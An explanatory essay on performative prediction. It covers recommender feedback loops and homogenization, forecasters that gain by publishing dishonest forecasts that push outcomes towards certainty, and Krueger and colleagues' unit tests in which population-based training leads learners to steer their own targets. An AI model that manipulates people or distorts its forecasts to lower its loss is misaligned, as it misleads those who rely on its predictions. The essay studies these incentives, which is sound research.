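# Telling an incentive to make targets predictable from feedback loops that only make them alike

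## Two reasons why the things a system predicts become more uniform

Many computer systems predict people's behaviour or what people produce. A recommender system, which picks songs, films or news stories for each user, usually ranks them by predicting what that user will click, buy or play. A credit model predicts who will repay a loan. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, predicts the next word of a text. These predictions can change what they predict, because people act on what a system shows them and their actions then become its new data. Over time, the people or the data may become more uniform. Training sometimes rewards the system for this change, but in other cases the change is an unrewarded by-product.

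Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, studied an early case, a free add-on to Apple's iTunes music player. While a listener played a song, the add-on listed the six artists most similar to that song's artist and offered their songs for sale. On registration, it copied the history of the listener's music library, so the researchers could see what people had added before they used it. They compared 858 people who joined in March 2007 with 858 who joined in May or later, when the add-on could not have affected the later group's behaviour between January and April. They matched the two groups on library size and downloading habits.

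The measure was a distance between pairs of listeners, from 0 (an identical mix of artists) to 1 (no artists in common). The average distance fell from 0.9903 to 0.9842 in the March group and from 0.9919 to 0.9910 in the control group. With tens of thousands of artists, almost every pair starts out close to 1. The March group's extra fall was small in absolute terms but over fourteen times the standard deviation of the average distance. Part of it came from people adding more music, which makes overlap more likely, and part from a more similar mix for any given amount of music. People chose when to join, so matching cannot rule out every other difference between the groups.

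Two different mechanisms could produce a result like this. One is a predictability incentive, in which a learner scores better by making the things it predicts easier to predict. If training scores a recommender on how well it forecasts plays, and listeners who share a taste are easier to forecast, then a recommender that draws listeners together scores better, and training will favour it. The other is a mechanical feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return as its inputs or training data and nothing rewards the effect this has. The iTunes add-on contained such a loop. When a listener bought a suggested song and later played it, that artist became the starting point for the next six suggestions.

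Hosanagar and colleagues describe the growing overlap as a side effect of recommenders, not a design goal. This alone does not rule out a predictability incentive, because training can reward an effect that no designer intended. The add-on's design is better evidence against one, because it matched artists mostly on the content of their music and put only about a tenth of the weight on other listeners' behaviour. Training therefore had little opportunity to reward those listeners' predictability. It is much less clear whether a service that constantly retrains on clicks has such an incentive.

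### Loss, targets and data that move

The target is whatever a system's prediction is scored against, such as a click, a repayment or the next word. The loss measures how far the prediction was from the target, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make the average loss small. Textbook theory assumes that the examples come from one fixed source that the predictions do not affect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a body of theory that drops this assumption. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The model's risk on any distribution D is its expected loss there, Risk(θ, D). Its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

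PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank loan. The model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves less accurate, because news of a clear road brings drivers onto it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its input data shift, but not because of its outputs. A collision alarm that helps drivers avoid crashes does cause a shift in its own data, and a welcome one. In a news feed, the shift can happen because some kinds of reader leave while others stay, or because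 the same readers come to like different stories.

A feedback loop requires a system to change people's behaviour and then be trained on the resulting data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop for recommenders as a cycle in which people's choices supply the training data and the recommendations influence later choices. A firm that deploys a model and never retrains it may well change behaviour without creating a feedback loop.

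Now suppose that a model φ is in use and produces today's data, and that the firm considers replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk in two:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) )

The term before the plus sign is the new model's loss on current data. The difference in the brackets is the change in loss from moving the data. They call reducing the first learning and reducing the second steering. They acknowledge that the identity is a tautology, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it is useful for showing that a low loss after deployment can have two sources.

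Suppose a service guesses whether a listener will next play jazz or folk, and each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1. At present 60 per cent of plays are jazz. Model A always guesses jazz and puts jazz at the top of the screen. It is wrong 40 per cent of the time on current data, but once it is in use, the prominent placing raises jazz to 75 per cent of plays and the model's error falls to 25 per cent. Its performative risk is 0.25, made up of 0.40 from the learning term, which is its error on current data, and −0.15 from changing what people play. Model B takes account of the hour of the day, is wrong 25 per cent of the time on current data and doesn't change what people play. Its performative risk is also 0.25, all of it from the learning term. Judged only by accuracy after launch, the two models look equally good.

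A negative steering term still does not show why the data moved in the model's favour. The firm may have put jazz at the top for some unrelated reason. Ordinary retraining makes the point more sharply. At each round it picks the parameters with the smallest loss on the data that the previous model left behind:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

A system that learns in this way is an influence-blind learner. It fits the data it receives and is not rewarded for changing later data, but it can still change them at every round. Under certain conditions on the loss and on how strongly the data react to the model, the sequence of models settles at what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a performatively stable model, which is optimal on the data it produces even though another model might have a lower performative risk. They compare the result to an echo chamber. A mechanical loop can therefore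 end with data that agree with the model, although training never rewarded the system for producing that agreement.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that a learner has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so can improve its performance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the word in nearly the same sense in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where one example is a recommender that might gain from making its users' behaviour more predictable. We can infer little about what a given system does from the existence of such an incentive, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages.

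A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score. For example, if some types of reader are easier to predict than others, driving away those who are harder to predict would raise a news feed's average accuracy. The incentive exists even if no training procedure could find this strategy.

The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Whether this happens depends largely on the training procedure. A myopic learner, one that trains only on the immediate result of each action, gets no signal about who will still be using the feed next month, so the incentive stays hidden from it. Adding an outer procedure that picks the best of several learners by their later results can reveal the incentive without changing the score itself, as happened in test environments that Krueger and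 colleagues built.

An incentive is pursued if the trained system acts on it. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because the system is not capable enough, because it is too hard to foresee which stories will drive readers away, or because another way of raising the score works better.

These stages call for different evidence. A diagram of what affects what can establish that an incentive is present, but whether it is revealed depends on how the system learns, and only the finished system's behaviour can show that the system pursues it. A podcast recommender at the streaming company Spotify shows how much training can vary between services that look the same to a user. According to Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, the industry almost always trains such systems on short-term measures. Spotify's system instead credits a recommendation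 with the listening habit that may grow from it over the following months. In one randomized comparison, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81 per cent over 60 days among the users affected, though this is not evidence that anyone became easier to predict. Training on such long-term effects could in principle reveal incentives that training on today's clicks would hide.

The reverse inference also fails because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. A designer who makes a recommender myopic may remove any reward for narrowing people's tastes and still find that their tastes narrow.

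### A definition that compares two training runs

How could anyone tell that a system pursues the incentive, and does not merely have effects? Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for recommenders that learn by trial and error from rewards, prompted partly by the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about feeds that learn to change their users for the sake of clicks. Let π be the policy that training produced, meaning the rule that assigns a recommendation to every situation. Let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender exploits its influence if there is at least one situation s in which the two differ:

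π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish exploitation from the weaker condition that such behaviour is "learnable", which holds when the recommender can affect preferences and would gain reward by doing so. "Learnable" is thus close to what Krueger and colleagues call "present". Exploitation concerns the final policy, and a simple recommender did learn to exploit in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

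The definition compares two rules for choosing recommendations and doesn't refer to a mind, so a lookup table could satisfy it. Accounts of intention require more. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires that an agent be at least potentially aware of what it intends and that it foresee the result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) assumes that one can understand the system as using a causal model of its environment, and says it is unclear how far this is true of language models. Carroll and colleagues define intent by a process of reasoning or planning, but say they are making no claim about an algorithm's theory of mind. The counterfactual test replaces these conditions, which are hard to check, with an experiment in which one cuts the link from recommendations to preferences and trains the system again. This is easy in a simulation, but nobody can cut the link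 on a live platform.

The definition can also wrongly count a recommender as exploitative when training never gave it credit for changing anyone's tastes. Suppose a myopic recommender's users grow fond of jazz because it has shown them jazz. After ten jazz songs it recommends another, because that is what they will now click. In the world without influence, the same users would still prefer folk after ten jazz songs, so the same training would have produced a policy that recommends folk. The two policies differ, so the test counts this as exploitation. When tastes change, a difference between π and π′ therefore shows exploitation only if there is also evidence that training rewarded the later effect. The problem does not arise when tastes stay fixed and only behaviour converges, because there is no influence on preferences to remove.

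### Becoming alike and becoming predictable

Homogenization means that behaviours or outputs become more alike, across people or across samples. Predictability means how small the error of the best available prediction is. People often confuse the two, but one can increase while the other decreases.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) provides two measures that make the difference exact. It places each item's genre on a number line. Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average genres, which measures how much users differ from one another. Intra-user diversity is the average of each user's own variance, which measures how widely a typical user ranges. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the total variance. A forecaster that knows a user's habits but nothing else useful does best to guess that user's average, and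 its expected squared error is the intra-user diversity. A forecaster that cannot tell users apart has to guess the overall average, and its expected squared error is the sum of both diversities.

Suppose Ana always plays genre 2 and Ben always plays genre 8. Inter-user diversity is 9, intra-user diversity is 0, and the best forecast for each of them has no error. Then a recommender leads each of them to play genre 2 or genre 8 at random, with equal probability. Ana and Ben now have identical listening habits, so inter-user diversity falls to 0, but they are much harder to predict, because the best forecast for either now has an expected squared error of 9.

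Suppose instead that Ana starts by choosing at random between genres 0 and 4, and Ben between 6 and 10. Their averages are 2 and 8, and predicting the average gives a squared error of 4 for each. A recommender then narrows Ana to genre 2 and Ben to genre 8. The distance between their averages stays the same, but the error for each falls from 4 to 0. A predictability incentive would favour this outcome, but a researcher who measured only how alike the two had become would detect no change.

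Simulations show that diversity between users and diversity within each user's consumption can change independently. In the one by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past consumption made users' averages more alike but had little effect on how varied each user's consumption was. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) found that users became more alike while each user's consumption became more varied. Using data from the music site Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Over two simulated years, each listener's plays became more concentrated, while the overlap between listeners fell very slightly. Variety is only a proxy for unpredictability, though. If someone plays seven genres in a fixed weekly order, a system can easily predict the genre from the day of the week.

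### Four effects that look similar

Uniformity has several well-known causes that don't require a predictability incentive. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own tastes warrant. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) measures it by comparing the popularity of what each user receives with that of what the same user chose before. Algorithmic confounding is the error of treating behaviour shaped by earlier recommendations as if it showed taste alone. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) found in simulations that this error makes users behave more alike even though their tastes never change. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of variety in general, in models repeatedly trained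 on generated data. Mode collapse occurs when a language model, after being tuned into an assistant, almost always gives one of a few answers although many others would be acceptable.

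## A forecaster that gains by pushing a yes-or-no outcome towards certainty

Popularity bias, algorithmic confounding and the two kinds of collapse can all occur without any reward for predictability. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) provides a case small enough to solve by hand, where the effect of that reward is easiest to see. A forecaster publishes the chance that some event will happen. People react to the forecast, and their reaction moves the chance either towards the forecast, as with the bank loan, or away from it, as with the traffic forecast. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

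### Forecast error and outcome uncertainty

Let q be the published forecast and p the chance of a yes once people have reacted. The outcome is 1 with probability p, for a loss of (1 − q)², and 0 with probability 1 − p, for a loss of q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

Expected loss = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecast error, which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The second is the outcome uncertainty, the loss that would remain even if the forecast were exactly right. It is 0.25 when the event is as likely as not, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. (This is a different division from the one into learning and steering, which compares losses on two sets of data.)

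When the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, a forecaster can reduce only the first term, and the best forecast is the true chance. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper, and squared error is a standard example. Once q affects p, the forecast also changes the second term, and an honest forecast is generally no longer the best one.

Suppose that the forecast and the chance are both 0.70, and that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance by 0.3 of a point. A forecast of 0.71 then produces a chance of 0.703. The squared forecast error rises from zero to about 0.00005, but the outcome uncertainty falls from 0.2100 to 0.2088, a change about 25 times as large. The first small exaggeration adds little error because squared error is flat around zero, whereas the uncertainty falls steadily as the chance moves away from one-half. Each further exaggeration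 adds more error than the last, so the learner stops where raising the forecast again would add as much error as it removes uncertainty.

The result does not depend on squared error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proves that in this kind of model, the honest forecast is not even a local optimum under any strictly proper scoring rule unless the true chance is 0, one-half or 1. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) allow any number of outcomes and a wide range of smooth responses, and find that the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. Their result covers the logarithmic score, which is the negative of the loss developers use to train language models to predict text.

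### The same forecast under positive and negative feedback

In the model, the chance is a mixture. Write p₀ for the undisturbed chance, the one that would hold if nobody reacted to forecasts. With positive feedback of 0.3, the chance after the reaction is

p = 0.7p₀ + 0.3q

With feedback of −0.3, the reaction pulls towards the opposite of the forecast:

p = 0.7p₀ + 0.3(1 − q)

Both are cases of one linear rule, which is simplest when all chances are measured from one-half. If a is the feedback, then

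p − ½ = (1 − |a|)(p₀ − ½) + a(q − ½)

Let the undisturbed chance be 0.70. An influence-blind learner fits data from before anyone reacted to a forecast, so it publishes 0.70. An influence-aware learner puts the rule for p into the expected loss and minimizes the result over q. As long as a is below one-half and the answer lies between 0 and 1, the minimum is at

q − ½ = (1 − |a|)(p₀ − ½) / (1 − 2a)

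With positive feedback of 0.3, the blind forecast of 0.70 leaves the chance at 0.70, because mixing 0.70 with 0.70 gives 0.70. The loss is 0.210, all of it from uncertainty. The aware forecast is 0.5 + 0.14/0.4 = 0.85, which raises the chance to 0.745. This forecast is more than ten percentage points too high, which adds 0.011 to the loss, but the uncertainty falls from 0.210 to 0.190, so the total loss falls to 0.201.

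With negative feedback of −0.3, the blind forecast of 0.70 lowers the chance to 0.58. The forecast is then wrong by 12 percentage points, and the event is harder to predict than before. The loss is 0.258. The aware forecast is 0.5 + 0.14/1.6 = 0.5875. Because it is closer to 0.5, it lowers the chance less, to 0.614, and the loss is 0.238.

| Feedback | Learner | Forecast | Resulting chance | Forecast error | Outcome uncertainty | Loss |
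|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | Blind | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | Aware | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| −0.3 | Blind | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| −0.3 | Aware | 0.5875 | 0.614 | 0.001 | 0.237 | 0.238 |

The aware forecast always differs from the resulting chance by the strength of the feedback times the forecast's distance from one-half. For the forecast of 0.85, this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any smooth response with feedback no stronger than this, the same quantity is an upper limit on the error of the forecast that scores best under squared error. A forecaster with little influence, or one whose forecasts stay close to one-half, therefore has little to gain from distortion.

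Tsoy and colleagues show that once positive feedback reaches 0.5, the aware learner forecasts a probability of 0 or 1. If the undisturbed chance is 0.70, a feedback of 0.375 is enough to make the learner forecast that the event is certain, although it then happens only about 81 per cent of the time. If the undisturbed chance is exactly one-half and the feedback is above 0.5, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same loss.

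### How much of each shift the incentive explains

The difference between the blind learner and the case with no influence is the mechanical part of a shift, the change that follows from publishing a forecast at all. The difference between the aware learner and the blind one is the part due to the incentive. With positive feedback, the mechanical part is zero and the incentive raises the chance by 0.045. With negative feedback, the mechanical part lowers the chance by 0.12 and the incentive raises it by about 0.034.

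Under negative feedback, the aware learner acted on its incentive and gained by making the event more predictable than the blind learner left it. The event still became harder to predict than it was when undisturbed, with its chance falling from 0.70 to 0.614, because the mechanical effect of the feedback was larger. An observer who saw only those two figures could mistake the fall for evidence against a predictability incentive.

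How much of the change is due to the incentive depends on which blind learner serves as the comparison. The one in the table publishes a single forecast from old data. If it instead retrains after each reaction, while the undisturbed chance stays at 0.70, its forecasts run 0.70, 0.58, 0.616, 0.605 and so on, settling at about 0.608. This is the honest forecast, because it matches the chance that results from publishing it. The incentive raises the chance only 0.006 above that value. Most of the rise from 0.58 to 0.614 therefore comes from correcting a mistake that ordinary retraining would also have corrected, and only the remainder comes from trading accuracy for certainty. Similarly, the honest forecast already achieves about 97 per cent of the reduction in loss from 0.258 to 0.238.

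This complication does not arise with positive feedback. The blind forecast of 0.70 is already honest, so the whole rise to 0.745 comes from the incentive.

### When the outcome arrives before the reaction

These calculations assume what Tsoy and colleagues call slow deployment, in which a forecast stays in place long enough for people to react before its loss is measured. Under rapid deployment, the outcome occurs before people react, so a forecast cannot affect the chance of the outcome it is scored on. The reaction changes only the chance of the outcome used to score the next forecast.

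A learner that minimises its loss over one period then has nothing to gain from distortion, and it forecasts 0.70. A learner that plans over two periods does have an incentive to distort. With positive feedback of 0.3 again and the two periods weighted equally, its best first forecast is about 0.766. This raises its loss in the first period from 0.210 to 0.214, but it moves the second period's chance to 0.720 and reduces the loss there to 0.202. The total is 0.416, compared with 0.420 for forecasting the true chance of 0.70 in both periods. In the second period the learner forecasts the true chance, because it has no later outcome to influence.

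Whether short-sighted training protects against this incentive therefore depends on timing. Under rapid deployment, a myopic learner receives no credit for the later period, so the incentive doesn't affect what it learns. Under slow deployment, the immediate loss already reflects people's reaction, and a myopic learner that tries different forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest loss would arrive at 0.85. An influence-blind learner would not, because it compares forecasts on data that it treats as fixed. Myopia and blindness to influence therefore have the same effect only when people react after the loss is measured.

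### Well-calibrated forecasts with a high loss

A natural safeguard would be to check that the forecaster is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the event happens 70 per cent of the time when it forecasts 70 per cent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, to any desired accuracy, even if people's response to the forecast jumps at some threshold, though the learner may need to randomize between forecasts. Social scientists have long doubted that public forecasts can be calibrated, since people may react by doing the opposite.

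Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a suitably calibrated forecaster is performatively stable, meaning it is optimal on the data it produces. Such a forecaster can still have very high performative risk.

In the counterexample, people respond to the forecast in a way that makes the true chance one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is at or below 50 per cent, and one point lower if it is above. No forecast is therefore exactly right. A forecaster that chooses at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it is right on average, so tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike can detect almost no discrepancy. Its expected loss is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 100 per cent makes the event happen 99 per cent of the time and has an expected loss of only 0.01.

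In the earlier formula, both forecasters have a forecast error of about 0.0001, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from outcome uncertainty. Calibration concerns only forecast error, so it doesn't measure how far a forecaster has pushed the world towards certainty. Poor calibration doesn't reveal the incentive either. Under negative feedback in the worked case, the blind learner's first forecast misses by 12 points and the aware learner's by less than three.

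Perdomo draws nearly the opposite lesson from such cases to Oesterheld and colleagues. Perdomo considers the calibrated forecaster in the example a poor one because it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and thinks a good predictor should steer. Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts that people can rely on when making decisions, and they regard a pull towards more certain outcomes as undesirable even when the forecasts are nearly accurate. The case for steering is weak if accuracy is the only goal. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 0 has the same loss as a forecast of 1, although the first nearly prevents the event and the second nearly guarantees it. Perdomo allows for a different loss that favours good outcomes, but steering would then serve that added goal, and the learner would no longer be gaining from predictability.

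Even a forecaster restricted to honest forecasts can have an incentive to push an outcome towards certainty, as a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers act on the forecast. Under the response that Oesterheld and colleagues specify, three forecasts would be exactly right if published: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The AI would therefore gain by avoiding 60 per cent, but its expected loss would be the same whether it calmed depositors with a forecast of 10 per cent or alarmed them with one of 90 per cent.

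In this example, a mechanical loop can reach the same two forecasts without any such preference. A blind learner repeatedly retrains on the chance that its last forecast produced. If it starts just above 60 per cent, it drifts up towards 90 per cent, and if it starts just below, it drifts down towards 10. Either way the event becomes easier to predict, although the learner never received credit for that. A near-certain outcome therefore doesn't prove that an incentive was at work, just as the less certain outcome under negative feedback didn't prove that one was absent.

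One response is to remove the uncertainty term from the loss. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that standard proper scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes. It proposes a score based on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it brings about. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast provide such an estimate, because the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages to (q − p)². A single outcome y is not enough, because (q − y)² includes the uncertainty. With that loss, the best forecast in the worked case is 0.70 under positive feedback and about 0.608 under negative feedback. In the bank example, all three honest forecasts would have a loss of zero, so the learner would have no reason to prefer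 the more certain ones, but also no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

### One variable, a straight line and a known response

The worked case assumes that the learner knows how people respond and can therefore pursue the incentive. In practice the learner would have to discover the response, and positive feedback can hide it. A blind forecast of 0.70 is followed by a chance of 0.70, as it would be if nobody responded to the forecast. The learner would have to issue a different forecast to see that the chance changes. Tsoy and colleagues also simulate learners that have to estimate the unknown quantities from data. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, assume only that the response is continuous, and find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their case study of German job seekers, the limit they can prove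 on a model's error loosens as its predictions send more people to job training.

The straight-line response is another simplification. Chan considers an alternative in which confident forecasts in either direction pull the chance towards one-half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. If the undisturbed chance is 0.70, the blind forecast lowers it to 0.668. The aware learner forecasts about 0.648 and leaves the chance at about 0.683. As with negative feedback, the incentive partly offsets the mechanical effect, but here the learner forecasts less confidently because confidence provokes the reaction. A learner that assumed the wrong kind of response could distort its forecasts in the wrong direction.

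The model also has a single chance for everyone, whereas most real predictors use what they know about each person. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) extends the linear response to classifiers that use such information. It shows how to use data collected before deployment to estimate a classifier's performative risk if the response is known, and it also covers responses that are only partly known.

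With one yes-or-no variable, becoming more predictable and becoming more alike are the same change. If two people's outcomes are independent and each has probability p of being yes, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which rises exactly when the uncertainty about each outcome falls. Moving p from 0.70 to 0.745 raises agreement from 58 to 62 per cent. With several groups of people, predictability and likeness can change separately, as they did for Ana and Ben, because a forecaster could push some groups towards a certain yes and others towards a certain no.

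## Test environments where a learner gives up accuracy now to make its target easier later

The forecaster in the worked case could exploit people's response because the calculation supplied that response. A training procedure has to find such a gain by itself. Krueger and colleagues built direct tests of whether it does, which they call unit tests, after the software engineering term for small checks of one behaviour. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, described a version with a single small environment.

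Each test offers an intended way to score well and a shortcut that lowers the score now but improves conditions at the next step. A learner fails if it takes the shortcut. The environments are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Two noisy targets and a hidden switch

The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error on both. The target y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y₁ also has mean 0, but a hidden switch controls its variance, which is σ² when the switch is on and zero when it is off. A prediction for y₂ above 0.5 turns the switch off for the next step, and any other prediction turns it on.

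At any single step, the best prediction for both targets is zero. Predicting c for y₂ raises its expected squared error from 1 to 1 + c², so a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss. It also makes y₁ certain to be 0 at the next step, which reduces the loss there by σ². Predicting this way at every step therefore lowers the average loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 2 per step. One that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 2.25 at first, while the switch is still on, and about 1.25 from then on. It predicts y₂ less accurately than the first learner, so its entire gain comes from steering y₁ to 0.

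Ordinary gradient training does not account for this gain. Stochastic gradient descent moves each prediction in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the current example, which for y₂ is on average towards zero. The gain comes one step later, as a smaller error on y₁, and no gradient connects that error to the earlier prediction of y₂. In the experiments, learners trained only this way almost always passed. The timing is the same as in rapid deployment in the forecasting model, where a myopic learner also had no reason to distort its predictions.

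### What changes when whole learners compete

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer procedure that leaves the loss as it is. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had devised it to tune hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent doesn't adjust. In the version for the unit tests, it works as follows:

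1. Many learners train in parallel by gradient descent, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. After a fixed number of steps, the interval, the procedure scores every learner on its loss at the last step.
3. It overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their weights.
4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, and gradient training resumes.

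Copying the weights matters a great deal because it lets the procedure pick out a particular prediction and spread it, many times in a single run. A procedure that chose just the learning rates could affect the predictions only indirectly.

Suppose σ² is 1 and random variation in the data has raised one learner's prediction for y₂ to 0.6. The switch in its environment is now off, so its expected loss is 1.36, compared with 2 for a learner that predicts zero. The procedure will tend to copy this learner, although no gradient favoured the higher prediction. This is because selection compares whole learners, each under the conditions that its own earlier predictions produced, while gradient descent compares slightly different predictions under fixed conditions.

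Gradient descent and selection then work against each other. If each gradient step removes, on average, 2 per cent of the prediction's distance from zero, a prediction of 0.6 falls below 0.5 after ten steps and to about 0.08 after a hundred. Selection at every step has several chances to copy the learner before its prediction falls below 0.5, whereas selection every hundred steps usually comes too late. Krueger and colleagues did find more failures with shorter intervals. Larger populations also failed more often, because they are more likely to contain a learner that has found the shortcut by chance, and selection can spread the shortcut from a single learner.

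The effect of the interval seems at odds with other research on the method. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that frequent selection makes population-based training favour settings that bring quick improvement, and that over long runs the method can fall behind a simple random search. But their intervals were a million or more interactions with the environment, and the gains at risk came later still. In the unit test the benefit arrives after one step, so even the shortest interval can capture it. Doulazmi and colleagues also found that copying successful learners improves results considerably when the procedure tunes no hyperparameters, which supports the view that copying weights has an effect of its own.

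### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other unit test involves no prediction. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and on its own previous one:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner cannot observe its previous move, and its training counts only the immediate reward, so a properly myopic learner will defect. The game tests whether training can produce behaviour that gives up reward now for better conditions later. It does not involve predictability itself, but an incentive to make targets predictable requires the same behaviour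 whenever people react only after the loss is measured.

The basic learner used REINFORCE, which makes a move more likely when a high reward follows it, and gave no weight to future rewards. It learned to defect. With population-based training added, large populations and short intervals often led to cooperation.

Cooperation may arise partly because the outer procedure optimizes over a longer time scale than the learner inside it. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward, so the longer time scale can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection can also exploit a correlation between a learner's present policy and the present state. A learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating just before, so its present reward tends to be higher.

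They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, with selection at every step and no gradient training. One learner switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the procedure copies it over another. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later, both earn −0.5 because both defected the step before, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The procedure then copies cooperators over defectors until all five cooperate again. A defector outscores the cooperators only on its first step, because even a single step's score depends partly on what was done the step before.

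To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms with only one of the two properties. In one control, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE procedure that maximized the total reward over the interval. Cooperation now appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer time scale causes cooperation.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer procedure and no weight on future rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each move earns. The learner chose the move with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random. In three of the first five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

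If each move followed past cooperation and past defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its moves. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 0.5 and gradually raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the learner defects repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time, and the estimate soon falls again. The learner has rarely cooperated in the meantime, so its estimate for cooperating still comes mostly from when it was mostly cooperating, and it switches back to cooperation. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

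The result is fragile. Across 30 runs, including the first five, ten learners mostly cooperated. Every run began with the previous move set to cooperation and with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this kind of start, the learner always came to defect. Cooperation did persist when some runs continued for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. The experiment shows that removing future rewards from an algorithm's objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is poor evidence about how often non-myopic behaviour occurs in practice.

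Economists have found the same cycle between separate pricing algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other and cooperate most of the time without planning to. The paper attributes this to each learner being slow to update its estimate for whichever move it rarely makes. Algorithms that update both estimates at the same speed avoid the cycle. In the game against one's past self, a learner that could also see what the other move would have earned would find that defecting earns half a point more every time.

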